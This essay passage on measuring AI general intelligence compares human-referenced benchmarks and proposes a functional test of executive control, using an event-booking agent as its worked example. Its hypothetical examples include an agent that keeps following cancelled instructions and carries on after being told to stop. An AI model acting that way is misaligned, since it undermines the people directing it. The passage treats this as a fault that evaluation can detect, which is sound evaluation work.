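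Human intelligence can be called general in the sense of broad, even if people cannot learn everything. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the comparison with humans by arguing that people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. Chollet accepts that human thought is highly specialised but still considers a human frame of reference necessary, because researchers can at present meaningfully assess only the tasks that matter to people. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved to run on the savanna and are useless in most of the universe, but people can also swim and climb Everest.

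Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no method beats all others when results are averaged over every possible problem. As Chollet points out, the theorem weights every possible problem equally, an assumption that doesn't hold in the real world. The theorem therefore can't show that broad competence at realistic tasks is out of reach.

Their own target also requires measuring what people can do, since a system has to be shown to exceed them at all of it. The proposal also leaves "useful" undefined. Measuring only how fast a system learns would favour one that had already learned something similar, which is why Chollet accounts for priors and experience.

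Their case for specialised tools is stronger. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need to inhibit habits or remember errands. But they suggest combining specialists into larger systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". Even if the specialists don't need executive control, whatever coordinates them has to choose the right one, notice when it fails and try another, which is much of what psychologists mean by the term.

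Human comparisons are also easy to understand. A minister with no technical training can make sense of "plans better than most adults", but probably not of a sum over all computable environments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has AI capability indicators whose levels are assigned by expert judgement. The ADeLe Team considers this less robust than using test results, but accepts that the simpler approach can be useful to policymakers.

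### A functional test of executive control

An executive target can also require only that a system hold a goal despite distractions, stop an action when it becomes outdated, and replan when the original plan no longer works. The system doesn't have to make human errors, work at human speed or reach a human percentile.

An evaluator could test this by running matched copies of the same task, as Ye did with tools that stopped working. Suppose an agent has to book a venue and email the guests. In one copy, an irrelevant message arrives halfway through. In another, the organiser cancels the email, and in a third, the venue becomes unavailable. Each copy needs its own control. The control for the third is a copy in which the replacement venue is the only option from the start. Without it, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent failed because it can't replan or because the replacement venue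 is harder to book.

If the agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs of every control, the results might look like this:

| Disturbance | Successful runs out of 100 | Share of control performance |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant message | 76 | 95% |
| Cancelled email | 60 | 75% |
| Venue unavailable | 40 | 50% |

This agent is hard to distract but poor at changing course. The three scores have to stay separate, because an agent that ignored every message would score perfectly on the first and very poorly on the second.

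The next table shows how each measure would treat a capable system whose only fault is that it keeps following cancelled instructions.

| Measure | Effect on the score | What the evaluator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Falls wherever the fault costs reward | Nothing precise, because nobody can calculate the score |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Falls if instructions change within a task | The system learns some tasks inefficiently |
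| Demand-based scales | Falls on questions with changing rules | The system is probably weak at learning |
| Remote Labor Index | Falls only if a project includes such a change | Some of the work was unacceptable |
| Functional test | Falls for cancelled instructions | The system doesn't stop when it should |

The functional test identifies the fault because the evaluator built the disturbance into it. This is also its main weakness, because the test covers only disturbances that someone thought of, and developers could train a system on those. Evaluators would therefore have to keep changing them. The test also provides little information about systems that rarely complete the undisturbed task, since they have hardly any performance to lose.

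The pass mark would depend on the work. Sending one in a hundred cancelled emails may be acceptable, but making one in a hundred cancelled payments probably isn't. People could take the same test for comparison, with their usual alarms and notes, but their scores wouldn't set the mark. A policymaker could understand a result such as "it carried on after being told to stop in 25 runs out of 100" without a percentile comparing the agent with adults.

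A functional test can't replace a measure of general capability, because a system could hold a goal perfectly and know almost nothing. The test would be most useful alongside a measure of real work, such as freelance projects. Evaluators could cancel instructions and block plans during some of the projects to find out how many failures come from poor control and how many from a lack of skill, such as drawing badly.
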